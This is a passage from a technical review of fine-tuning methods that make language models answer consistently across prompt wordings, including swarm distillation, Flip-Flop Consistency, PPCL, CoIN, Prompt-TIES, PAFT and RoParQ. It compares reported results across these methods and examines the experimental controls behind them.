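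Here q̂ᵢ is the frozen output under template i, and pⱼ is the trainable output under template j. The frozen output under each template is a target for the trainable outputs under the others. Hejabi and colleagues proved that, on average, this moves every output towards the mean of all the outputs.

This loss contains no information about which answer is right. Suppose there are two possible answers and each template's output could move independently. The push on each template's log-odds is the mean probability minus that template's own probability. These pushes sum to zero, so the average log-odds never changes. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 would meet at 0.75, and 0.1 and 0.5 would meet at 0.25. Any improvement in the templates' combined answer must therefore come from shared parameters, through which training on one question changes the answers to others.

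Zhou and colleagues applied the method to T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on many other tasks, and tested it on 11 datasets. As a control, they ran self-distillation, in which each template supplies the target only for itself. The table gives the accuracy of the output averaged over all templates and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between templates after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

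| Dataset | T0-3B | Self-distillation | Swarm distillation | Kappa, T0-3B → swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 64.6% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| ANLI R1 (a harder version of the same task) | 34.6% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest ending) | 27.8% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 0.16 → 0.40 |
| COPA (choose the cause or effect) | 78.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 0.59 → 0.70 |
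| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 50.3% | 50.3% | 55.4% | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 69.2% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 0.26 → 0.46 |
| Average of all 11 | 52.4% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 0.38 → 0.44 |

Accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets, by 2.4 points on average. Self-distillation alone gave 1.3 of those points, even though it never compares two templates. Its target covers only the permitted answers, while the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, so the training probably shifts probability onto the permitted answers. On COPA, this accounts for nearly all of the gain.

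RTE had the largest gain, 10.6 points, but Zhou and colleagues tuned their training settings on the same labelled RTE questions they tested on. Without RTE, the average gain is 1.6 points. The results with the 11-billion-parameter T0 are better evidence, because the team didn't retune the settings for that model. Accuracy rose on all four datasets they tried, with gains from 1.9 points on WSC to 10.6 on HellaSwag, though they ran each experiment only once.

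Agreement, measured by kappa, didn't always rise with accuracy. On WSC, kappa nearly doubled while accuracy fell by 11 points, and on ANLI R1, kappa fell while accuracy rose by 4 points.

### How Zhou and colleagues prevented collapse

Besides freezing the target, Zhou and colleagues trained only a very small LoRA adapter, and they used kappa to decide when to stop. If P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from how often the model gives each answer, then

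$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.5, and an observed agreement of 0.91 gives a kappa of 0.82. If 95% of the answers are "yes", Pₑ is 0.905, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.05. Kappa falls as one answer takes over, and Zhou and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before kappa began to decline steadily.

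Training all the parameters without selecting a checkpoint reduced average accuracy to 39.7%, and the model collapsed on almost every dataset. That run used the frozen target, so the target evidently doesn't prevent collapse by itself. With LoRA alone, average accuracy was 49.3%, still below the original model's. Checkpoint selection alone gave 53.7%, and combining it with LoRA gave 54.8%.

Kappa can still be high when a model's answers agree but are wrong, provided the model uses each answer often enough. This was the problem on WSC, where a better checkpoint was more accurate than the original model, but finding it required labels.

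### The same method on open-ended replies

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found that swarm distillation made chat models worse. They used LoRA to train three Llama-2 chat models on 10,000 prompts and their paraphrases, with the model's reply to one wording as the target for another. They stopped training when a label-free measure of consistency began to worsen. Each test prompt had eleven wordings, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies against its own replies. The table gives win rates before and after training. The spread is the standard deviation across wordings.

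| Model | Original wording | Average wording | Worst wording | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 25.6% → 18.3% | 19.5% → 19.3% | 5.4% → 3.9% | 13.3 → 12.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 27.5% → 25.9% | 24.0% → 22.1% | 4.8% → 6.0% | 16.3 → 14.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 32.2% → 29.3% | 29.2% → 26.4% | 9.4% → 8.0% | 15.6 → 14.8 |

The spread narrowed for every model, but the average win rate also fell, by 0.2, 1.9 and 2.7 points. It is doubtful that the 70B model became more consistent, because its spread grew from 53% to 56% of its average win rate, and the narrowing in absolute terms came mostly from good replies getting worse. Only the 13B model did better on the worst wording.

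Cao and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to their own replies, which may be worse than the data they originally learned from. Hejabi and colleagues blame the use of an average as the training target. Cao and colleagues also generated a single reply by averaging the next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings, which is close to the target of swarm distillation. For the 13B model, this reply won only 17.3% of the time, well below the win rate of the average wording, so a poor target may explain the damage. But for the 7B and 70B models it won 22.4% and 31.4% of the time, above the average wording, and training still didn't help. Overfitting is the more likely cause for these models, though no control run separates the two explanations.

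The models' tasks and earlier training can explain why these results differ from those of Zhou and colleagues. T0 was choosing among a few permitted answers on tasks it hadn't trained on, so it could gain from learning the format. The Llama-2 models had already been trained extensively to write replies, so they could learn little from copying their own output.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

Flip-Flop Consistency, a method from Hejabi and colleagues, replaces the average with a majority vote. If three templates give the right one of two answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, averaging picks the right answer, but voting picks the wrong one by two to one. Voting does better when a single template is confidently wrong.

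1. The model scores every permitted answer under every template by its average log-probability per token. The highest-scoring answer is that template's vote.

2. If more than half of the templates vote for the same answer, that answer becomes the pseudo-label, which stands in for a true label. Otherwise, the program skips the question.

3. A cross-entropy term trains the model to give the pseudo-label under every template. This is ordinary fine-tuning on several wordings, except that the label may be wrong.

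4. The program ranks the templates that voted with the majority by how far the pseudo-label's score exceeds that of the best rival. The top few form the confident group. All the others form the unconfident group, including any majority voters that didn't make the cut. If the vote is unanimous and the typical margin is large, every template goes into the confident group.

5. A Jensen–Shannon term draws the outputs in the confident group together.

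6. A KL term draws each unconfident output towards the confident group's average.

The weight on the KL term adapts to each question:

$$w = f_{\min} + (f_{\max} - f_{\min})\,\sigma(\Delta/t)$$

Δ is the confident group's average score for the pseudo-label minus the unconfident group's, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and t sets how quickly the weight changes with Δ. For RTE, Hejabi and colleagues set the weight's limits to 0.05 and 0.35 and t to 2.2. The weight is then 0.20 when the groups have equal scores and 0.27 when Δ is 2.2 nats. Since the confident group usually scores higher, the weight is mostly in the upper half of its range.

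They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues had used. The table averages the results.

| Training | Mean F1 | Observed agreement | Spread of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 66.9% | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 48.9 | 66.5% | 9.6 |
| Pseudo-label cross-entropy only | 55.9 | 78.5% | 7.0 |
| Full Flip-Flop Consistency | 56.5 | 78.5% | 6.7 |

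The full method raised agreement by 11.62 points and mean F1 by 8.94. Swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.38 points and raised mean F1 by 1.40. More than half of the full method's mean F1 gain came from HellaSwag, where F1 rose from 35 to 70, and ANLI R1, where it rose from 39 to 58.

The third row, which is the closest here to a zero-weight control, shows gains of 11.68 points in agreement and 8.36 in F1. On average, the divergence terms therefore added about 0.6 points of F1 and did not increase agreement. Cross-entropy on pseudo-labels evidently favours agreement, as it does on true labels. The effect of the divergence terms varied by dataset. They raised agreement by 4.6 points and F1 by 2.6 on HellaSwag, but lowered agreement by 3 to 4 points on ANLI R2 and R3. The average F1 gain of 0.6 points could be noise, because there is only one figure per dataset and no range across repeated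 runs.

There is little sign that a stronger penalty would have helped much, although the penalty may have been too weak to matter. F1 rose by an average of 0.5 points on the six datasets where neither divergence term could have a weight above 0.10, and by 0.7 points on the five datasets with larger weights.

Hejabi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the full method raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0. They didn't run the cross-entropy-only version on Llama, so the ablation results come only from Qwen.

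Their training uses no labels, but they chose the settings by hand for each dataset and kept the checkpoint with the highest F1 on a labelled validation set of up to 1,000 questions. A developer without labels couldn't select a checkpoint this way and should expect a smaller gain, or occasionally a collapse like those in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. A developer with 1,000 labelled questions could train on some of them.

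### When the majority is wrong

Hejabi and colleagues found that on both WSC and WiC, agreement rose while F1 fell slightly. On WSC, agreement went from 74.3% to 75.2% and F1 from 42.4 to 41.7. On WiC, agreement went from 85.0% to 87.0% and F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

The original model's majority labels had an F1 of 83.1 on RTE, but only 38.7 on WSC and 1.2 on WiC. F1 on a yes/no task ignores correct "no" answers, so the WiC score doesn't mean that nearly all the labels were wrong. On a balanced set of 1,000 questions, it would mean that the majority said "yes" to only about 3 of the 500 questions where "yes" was right. The model was already close to answering "no" to everything, and training on its votes pushed it further that way. Requiring a majority doesn't prevent this, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer will almost always have one, as this model did on 99.6% of questions.

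A model can improve even when the majority labels are poor. On HellaSwag, the labels had an F1 of only 37.8, yet the trained model reached 70.3. The model may already have been able to recognise the right ending but not to express it reliably through the templates. If the errors in the labels are fairly random, the model can still learn the pattern in the correct ones. But if the errors are systematic, such as always answering "no", the model can learn those too.

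### New datasets and new templates

Hejabi and colleagues also tested each trained Qwen model on datasets it hadn't trained on. Across 80 pairs of training and test datasets, F1 rose by 7.6 points on average and agreement by 7.5. F1 improved in 74 pairs and agreement in 64. These averages are somewhat inflated because they exclude the three weakest datasets (CB, WSC and WiC) as training sources, though they include them as tests.

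Training on just 300 examples from COPA raised F1 on the other datasets by 11.8 points, more than the average gain from training and testing on the same dataset. Much of the improvement must therefore come from a general skill, perhaps reading the templates and keeping to the permitted answers, rather than from knowledge of a particular task.

One experiment used the first five templates of RTE and of each of the three ANLI datasets for training, and five others for testing. F1 and agreement generally improved on the unseen templates. Training on ten ANLI templates instead of five usually improved results further, although they fell slightly on ANLI R3. All the templates come from one public collection, so the test doesn't cover typing errors or the looser wording of real users.

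### Keeping only the answers that agree

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) chose training data by whether a model's answer agreed with its own judgment of that answer, and added no penalty. The two can disagree. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

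One method asks a model for an answer, then asks the same model to check it. It keeps only the pairs in which the two responses agree, and fine-tunes the model on both responses with ordinary cross-entropy. The improved model can then generate data for another round. A model that called every answer correct would pass a simple consistency test, so the researchers sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, or showed the answer beside an alternative in random order. With these changes, a model that always gives the same judgement is consistent only about half the time.

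The table averages six tasks for Alpaca-30B. Answer quality combines accuracy on some tasks with GPT-4's grades on others.

| Training | Consistency | Accuracy in judging answers | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 79.9% | 63.9% |
| All pairs, no filter | 63.4% | 81.1% | 64.2% |
| Agreeing pairs, one round | 85.9% | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| Agreeing pairs, two rounds | 93.0% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
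| Agreeing pairs, three rounds | 94.1% | 88.4% | 73.9% |

In the abstract, consistency rises from 60% to 93%, but the 60% is for a model that didn't reason step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. The comparable starting point is 65.1%.

The unfiltered run is a good control, and it shows that the filter accounts for most of the gain. Li and colleagues explain that answers are more likely to be right when both responses agree. On factual questions, the share of exact matches was 10% higher among the agreeing pairs. But the filter mainly improved judging. The quality of the factual answers rose only from 66.3% to 67.5% after three rounds, compared with 68.4% for unfiltered training.

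In the third round, consistency rose again while answer quality fell by 3.6 points, so a developer who watched only consistency would have kept the worse model. Most of the fall came from a puzzle in which the model has to change one number in an equation. On that puzzle, the share of right answers dropped from 62.5% to 47.5%, but consistency stayed at about 97%.

The filter also needs a fairly capable model to start with. With Alpaca-7B, consistency in judging whether replies were harmful rose from 58% to 71%, but accuracy was 85%, compared with 90% for unfiltered training. Li and colleagues suspect that too many of the small model's agreeing pairs were wrong.

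### Newer methods that reward agreement

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, which samples several answers, gives each a reward and makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A common label-free reward is 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The samples usually come from a single wording of the question, so the model can get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

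Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, made this harder by using two wordings. The majority answer to a rephrased question serves as the label for the original, and the other way round. A wrong answer then keeps its reward only if it wins the vote under both wordings. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics questions, with these results:

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
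|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Majority vote, one wording | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Majority vote across two wordings | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| True labels | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |

Using two wordings improved accuracy on three of the four tests. The average accuracy with two wordings, 60.3%, equals the average with true labels, but only because of GSM8K, as true labels did better on the other three tests. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28% to about 90% under every method. That gain is too large to be new mathematical ability, and the base model probably learned to finish its answers in the expected form.

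Such results depend heavily on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the single-wording majority reward on several combinations of model and subject. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions, the reward rose sharply, then performance fell. The only combination that remained stable was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics questions.

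*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on self-generated labels that fit together well. Simple logical rules exclude trivial solutions, such as giving every item the same label. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the method performed as well as training on true labels.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains models that answer from retrieved documents, rewarding each answer for its word overlap with the answers to paraphrases of the same question. For short factual questions, the researchers added a reward for matching the known answer, so those results also depend on labels. They left this reward out for long answers, where no single reply is correct and a drop in quality is hardest to detect.

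## Does the penalty beat simply training on more wordings?

The simplest way to use several wordings of each question without a penalty is to put them all in the training data with the same target answer and leave the loss unchanged. The developer then has no penalty weight to choose and doesn't have to keep a question's wordings in the same batch. Cross-entropy on several wordings already trains the model towards giving them the same answer, so a penalty is only worth adding if it improves on that.

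The results so far are mixed, and most come from researchers testing their own methods. Frederic Sadrieh's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, has the widest comparison and uses PPCL and CoIN only as baselines.

### The Potsdam comparison

Sadrieh assembled 48 training datasets, mostly for question answering, summarisation and classification. The 11 test datasets cover tasks that never appear in training, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset has several human-written templates. A penalty on disagreement only makes sense between templates with the same target answer, so every method trained on the largest group of such templates in each dataset. Ten datasets were excluded because that group had fewer than three templates, which left 38 with an average of 5.3 templates each.

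The four models were Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, none of them previously instruction-tuned. Sadrieh trained all the parameters of the two smaller models and used LoRA adapters for the two larger ones.

The main score is Rouge-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer. An exact match scores 100. The main measure of robustness is conditional local variance, which counts an example as solved if its score reaches 37.5 under at least one template. It is calculated separately for each example. This matters because averaging each template's scores over the whole dataset first removes, on average, 54% of the gap between an example's best and worst template, since a template that suits one example often fails on another.

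Sadrieh tried three ways of arranging the wordings:

- Shuffled: each batch is a random mixture of examples and wordings.
- One at a time: each batch uses a single template, and the same examples then come back under the next template.
- All in one batch: each batch contains every wording of a few examples. PPCL uses this arrangement because it compares the outputs on different wordings within a batch.

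The table gives the average Rouge-L score on the unseen tasks, with the conditional local variance in brackets (lower is better).

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording (first template) | 48.07 (0.149) | 63.77 (0.036) | 52.11 (0.133) | 58.49 (0.033) |
| Several wordings, shuffled | 52.19 (0.114) | 65.76 (0.031) | 54.76 (0.124) | 59.87 (0.033) |
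| Several wordings, one at a time | 53.97 (0.115) | 64.91 (0.029) | 53.93 (0.124) | 57.96 (0.033) |
| Several wordings, all in one batch | 50.40 (0.119) | 64.00 (0.034) | 54.66 (0.111) | 56.09 (0.034) |
| PPCL | 52.09 (0.124) | 65.45 (0.022) | 51.11 (0.143) | 56.93 (0.036) |
| CoIN | 50.99 (0.119) | 64.32 (0.035) | 54.47 (0.130) | 59.40 (0.030) |
| Gradient merging (described below) | 50.02 (0.067) | 64.26 (0.026) | 54.08 (0.056) | 54.96 (0.034) |

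Training on shuffled wordings gave the highest average score on every model except Llama3.2-1B, where training on one template at a time did better. Neither CoIN nor PPCL beat shuffling on average score for any model.

PPCL did best on Llama3.1-8B. According to the text of the thesis, it led on every metric for this model, but in the appendix it led on only two of the four, with the lowest variance and the highest score under the worst template (56.28, against 52.33 for shuffling). Its average was slightly below that of shuffling, and its score under the best template, 71.78, was the lowest of all ten runs on this model. So the gap between good and bad wordings narrowed from both ends, much as a symmetric penalty pulls the 0.9 down and the 0.5 up in the worked example. For many uses that would be a good trade-off, because the average score hardly changed.

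PPCL did less well on the two Qwen models. On Qwen3-0.6B, it scored lower than all three runs that used a single wording. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 1.6 points lower than training on the first wording alone, but higher than training on only the second or only the third. Its variance was the highest of the ten methods on both models.

### How much of the shortfall comes from the penalty

PPCL differs from shuffled training by adding a penalty and by putting all the wordings of an example in one batch. The nearest zero-weight control is the run that uses the same batch arrangement but trains only on cross-entropy. With this control, we can split the difference between PPCL and shuffling into the effect of the batch arrangement and the effect of the penalty.

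| Model | Shuffled → all in one batch | Adding the penalty | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | −1.79 | +1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −1.76 | +1.45 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.10 | −3.55 | −3.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.78 | +0.84 | −2.94 |
| Average | −1.86 | +0.11 | −1.75 |

On average, the batch arrangement accounts for the entire shortfall. The penalty raised the average score on three of the four models, but for the two Llama models the gain only offset the harm done by the arrangement, and for Qwen3-8B the gain was smaller than the harm. The arrangement probably does harm because batches contain fewer different examples. If every example has five wordings, an update on 256 prompts covers only about 51 examples. Sadrieh also suspects that the wordings' gradients interfere with each other.

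The penalty improved consistency less than it improved the average score. Compared with the control, it cut the variance by a third on Llama3.1-8B but raised it by 28% on Qwen3-0.6B and by about 5% on Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B. The score under the worst template rose by 8.2 points on Llama3.2-1B and 5.5 on Llama3.1-8B, barely changed on Qwen3-8B, and fell by 7.8 on Qwen3-0.6B.

The learning rate may explain the bad result on Qwen3-0.6B better than the penalty does. PPCL trained this model at 1 × 10⁻⁵, a third of the control's rate and the lowest value in the search. Even on its training tasks, it scored 3.9 points below the control, and its outputs differed more between templates, although the control had no penalty. At an exact minimum of the training loss, increasing the penalty's weight can't increase disagreement on the training data, so this run probably stopped well short of one. On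 Qwen3-8B, where the two learning rates matched, the penalty raised the average score by 0.84 points and hardly affected the variance.

Rouge-L also penalises a right answer in the wrong form. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* therefore includes a second measure, which counts an answer as right if the model gives the correct option a higher likelihood than the others. On this measure, PPCL was better than the control by 0.9 points on Llama3.2-1B, 4.0 on Llama3.1-8B and 0.3 on Qwen3-0.6B, and worse by 0.1 on Qwen3-8B. Compared with shuffling, it was 2.3 points better on Llama3.1-8B and 0.2 to 1.4 worse on the others, so on average the two tied. Most of the Rouge-L loss on Qwen3-0.6B therefore came from the form of the generated answers, not from giving wrong options a higher likelihood. The Qwen models scored only 47 to 50% on this measure, and random guessing would score about 42%. Their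 scores are too low for a ceiling to explain why they are all so similar, although Sadrieh plays down the measure because capable models quickly reach its ceiling.

Differences of a point or two mean little, because each figure comes from a single training run. The significance tests in the thesis resample the test examples, so they don't account for variation between runs. That variation may be large. Llama3.2-1B scored 52.7 after training on two templates per dataset, 49.1 after three and 52.2 after the full set, and the third template is unlikely to have done that much harm. The drop in variance and the better worst-case score on Llama3.1-8B are too large to dismiss so easily, but they come from one model.

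Other reasons for caution are that the thesis is not peer-reviewed, it covers only one penalty method, with a weight tuned on one model, and nearly all the test answers are short. Sadrieh was also proposing a rival method, gradient merging, and so had little reason to get the best out of PPCL, though also no reason to favour shuffling over it.

The comparison omits the most useful run. PPCL as first published compares only two versions of each example, so a batch of 256 prompts could hold two wordings of each of 128 different examples. Training on such batches with and without the penalty would separate its effect from that of putting five or more wordings of an example in one batch. As it stands, the comparison gives a developer no general reason to expect better accuracy from PPCL than from shuffled wordings, though it doesn't show that penalties are useless.

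### Does the penalty carry over to new tasks?

Sadrieh also checked whether the penalty had reduced the divergence between the model's outputs under different templates, which it was meant to do. The table compares this divergence for PPCL and its control, using the probabilities for the first token of the answer. The trained tasks use new examples but the same templates as in training.

| Model | Trained tasks, without → with penalty | Unseen tasks, without → with penalty |
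|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.0257 → 0.0242 | 0.0814 → 0.0879 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.0250 → 0.0206 | 0.0580 → 0.0617 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0295 → 0.0357 | 0.0795 → 0.1016 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0628 → 0.0556 | 0.0700 → 0.0690 |

On the two Llama models, PPCL had the lowest divergence of any method on the trained tasks but higher divergence than the control on the unseen tasks. PPCL apparently made the models more consistent only on particular templates and tasks.

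Low divergence was also a good predictor of low variance in scores only on the trained tasks. For each model, Sadrieh ranked the seven methods that train on several wordings by divergence and by variance of scores, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation averaged 0.71 across the four models on the trained tasks and 0.13 on the unseen ones. Although there were only seven methods, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

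PPCL had no clear advantage over shuffling even on the trained tasks. It scored 78.3 on Llama3.1-8B, against 78.2 for shuffling, and trailed by 1.7 to 6.7 points on the other models. Poor transfer, which Sadrieh blames for PPCL's failure, therefore can't be the whole explanation. On Llama3.2-1B, PPCL's divergence was about a quarter lower than shuffling's, but the variance of its scores was slightly higher.

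The penalty may have been too weak. In the control runs, the divergence on the trained tasks was only 0.011 to 0.028 when averaged over the whole answer, as in the training loss. Cross-entropy on several wordings had already brought the outputs close together, so a penalty with a weight of 1 had little divergence left to remove.

Training on more wordings also has a transfer problem. Sadrieh trained the two small models on one, two, three or all of the usable templates in each dataset, without a consistency penalty.

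| Templates per dataset | Llama3.2-1B, trained tasks | Llama3.2-1B, unseen tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, trained tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1 (0.066) | 48.1 (0.149) | 62.2 (0.070) | 52.1 (0.133) |
| 2 | 66.1 (0.052) | 52.7 (0.127) | 65.9 (0.053) | 53.2 (0.130) |
| 3 | 67.8 (0.043) | 49.1 (0.120) | 67.7 (0.045) | 53.8 (0.125) |
| 5.3 on average | 70.5 (0.027) | 52.2 (0.114) | 69.8 (0.033) | 54.8 (0.124) |

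On the trained tasks, going from one template to the full set cut the variance by more than half, though part of that improvement comes from testing on templates the model has already seen. On the unseen tasks, the variance fell by 23% for Llama3.2-1B and only 7% for Qwen3-0.6B. Developers should therefore collect wordings for the tasks the model will do, whether or not they use a penalty. Even a few wordings help, since the second template brought the largest gain in score on the trained tasks.

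Choosing one good template does not replace training on several. Sadrieh retrained each small model using, for each dataset, the template that had scored best in the shuffled run. Llama3.2-1B then scored 44.9 on the unseen tasks, lower than with the first template. The same template was best for both models on only about 30% of the datasets.

CoIN fell short for a different reason. Its loss acts on the hidden state at the last token of the answer, when the model has already read the answer. At that token, rewordings of one example were more similar than different examples were by 0.74 to 0.79 on the unseen tasks, compared with less than 0.07 for every other method. But at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to start answering, CoIN's gap was much smaller, and on the Llama models it was smaller than with plain shuffling.

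As a fix, Sadrieh applied the loss at the last token of the prompt on the two small models. The gap at that token rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 on both. Rouge-L fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and by 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B, and the variance did not improve. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the training changed the hidden states as intended and robustness still didn't improve.

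Flip-Flop Consistency did carry over to new datasets, but most of its gain came from cross-entropy, not from its divergence terms.

### Merging the gradients instead

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* also proposes an alternative that keeps the loss unchanged but combines the gradients from different wordings differently. Each wording of an example produces its own gradient, a list of numbers the optimiser uses to decide the direction and size of each parameter's update. Ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, and the magnitude of the averaged gradient was about a fifth smaller than the average magnitude of the individual gradients.

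Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for merging separately trained models. It has three steps:

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.

2. For each parameter, add up what is left across the wordings. The sign of the sum becomes the chosen direction.

3. Average only the entries that point in that direction, and ignore the rest.

If three wordings give a parameter gradients of +0.9, +0.6 and −0.3, ordinary averaging moves the parameter by 0.4. Prompt-TIES drops the −0.3 and averages the other two, which moves the parameter by 0.75. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes entries at random in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

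On the two small models, Prompt-TIES cut the conditional local variance by 44% and 50% compared with the run that averages the same gradients, a much larger drop than PPCL or CoIN achieved on either model. The average score fell by 0.4 and 0.6 points. It isn't obvious that Prompt-TIES should help, because gradients cancel where the wordings disagree, and one might want training to leave those parameters alone.

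The size of the drop depends on the measure, though. If an example counts as solved only when at least one template gives an exact match, the drop is 25% on Llama3.2-1B and 35% on Qwen3-0.6B. On the measure that ranks the permitted answers, it is 11% and 2%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be in what the model writes rather than in which answer it ranks as most likely.

The metric can also improve when a model becomes consistently wrong, because it leaves out examples that fail under every template. Sadrieh tested six difficult COPA questions under seven templates each. With shuffled training, Llama3.2-1B gave varying answers to all six questions and got 20 of 42 answers right. With Prompt-TIES, it got 29 right and answered four of the questions the same way under every template. One of those four answers was wrong. When asked what happened after a couple got engaged, the model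 chose "They took some time apart" under all seven templates, while the shuffled model had been right under three. The variance then excludes this question, so the score improves even though the answers got worse. The six questions were also the ones on which the shuffled model's answers varied most, so some improvement was likely with any other model.

Prompt-TIES mostly lost its advantage on the two large models. It still cut the variance by 23% on Llama3.1-8B, but less than PPCL did, and it made no improvement on Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh blames LoRA, citing work that found separately trained adapters hard to merge because they don't share a coordinate system. That explanation is doubtful here because the gradients for different wordings all come from the same adapter at the same moment, so they do share coordinates. Model size could equally be the cause, since only the large models used LoRA.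 Running LoRA on a small model would show whether LoRA or model size is responsible.

Merging also takes more memory, because the program has to keep a separate gradient for each wording until it combines them.

### A negative result with a sentence encoder

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* found no benefit from a consistency loss in its SetFit experiment either, and the loss raised training time on MASSIVE from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. But only the penalised run used the altered copies, so the experiment can't show what the penalty adds beyond the extra wordings.

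The drop in consistency on the harder dataset is even less informative. SetFit without the penalty reached only 21.6% accuracy in that experiment, but 55.3% in the paper's main results on the same benchmark with the same number of examples per class. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and something probably went wrong in the setup.

### How far better data can go

If most of the benefit comes from extra wordings, it matters how they are chosen and used. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, trained on hundreds of them. They asked ten commercial language models to write 40 prompts each for a task, half with human-written examples to imitate and half without. The prompts written without examples were more varied but not always good, which the researchers wanted because users' prompts aren't always good either. They set aside about one prompt in nine for testing. During training, they picked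 a prompt at random, used it for a fixed number of steps and then picked another. Each example passed through the model only once per epoch, so training took about as much computation as with a single prompt.

The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B with a LoRA adapter. Each cell gives the mean accuracy over the unseen test prompts, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets. The results in the middle column use a single prompt chosen by ZOPO, an automatic search for good prompts.

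| Task | One prompt written by a person | One prompt chosen by search | Many prompts (PAFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 92.4% (2.8) | 92.5% (2.4) | 93.8% (0.7) |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 77.9% (2.4) | 83.5% (2.2) | 89.3% (0.6) |
| WinoGrande (pronoun reference) | 78.2% (8.0) | 74.8% (3.8) | 82.1% (0.8) |
| RACE, middle-school reading | 79.9% (6.3) | 83.5% (5.1) | 87.3% (2.2) |
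| RACE, high-school reading | 81.1% (4.5) | 82.4% (4.5) | 85.2% (1.7) |

PAFT raised accuracy and narrowed the spread on every task. It averaged 87.6% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best single-prompt method. The paper gives PAFT's average standard deviation as 1.57 points, but its five individual figures average 1.22. The average for the same single-prompt method was 3.61.

This is a large gain without any penalty. But the training and test prompts came from the same ten models and the same tasks, which makes the test much easier than Sadrieh's. The fine-tuned baselines all used a single prompt, so the results show that training on many wordings beats training on one, but they don't compare it with a penalty. PAFT's schedule for changing prompts also isn't clearly the best. In the Potsdam comparison, simple shuffling scored 0.8 to 1.9 points higher on three of the four models than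 the "one at a time" schedule, which imitates PAFT's.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) changed the training examples instead. Each example contains a multiple-choice question and a paraphrase, and the instructions tell the model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and check that it would still choose the same option. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Choi tested three models on questions in three wordings, each with the options in eight orders. The spread below is the standard deviation of a question's accuracy across its three wordings, averaged over questions and converted from Choi's logarithmic score.

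| Model and subject | Accuracy before → after | Spread before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 points |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 points |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 points |
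| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 points |

Accuracy and consistency improved together in four of the six rows. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy. Choi calls this decline minor, but it is larger than most of the losses reported for penalties. Mistral gained 6 points of accuracy in mathematics and became slightly less consistent. Training on more wordings can therefore also improve consistency while reducing accuracy, so a developer who changes only the data still has to check for that loss.

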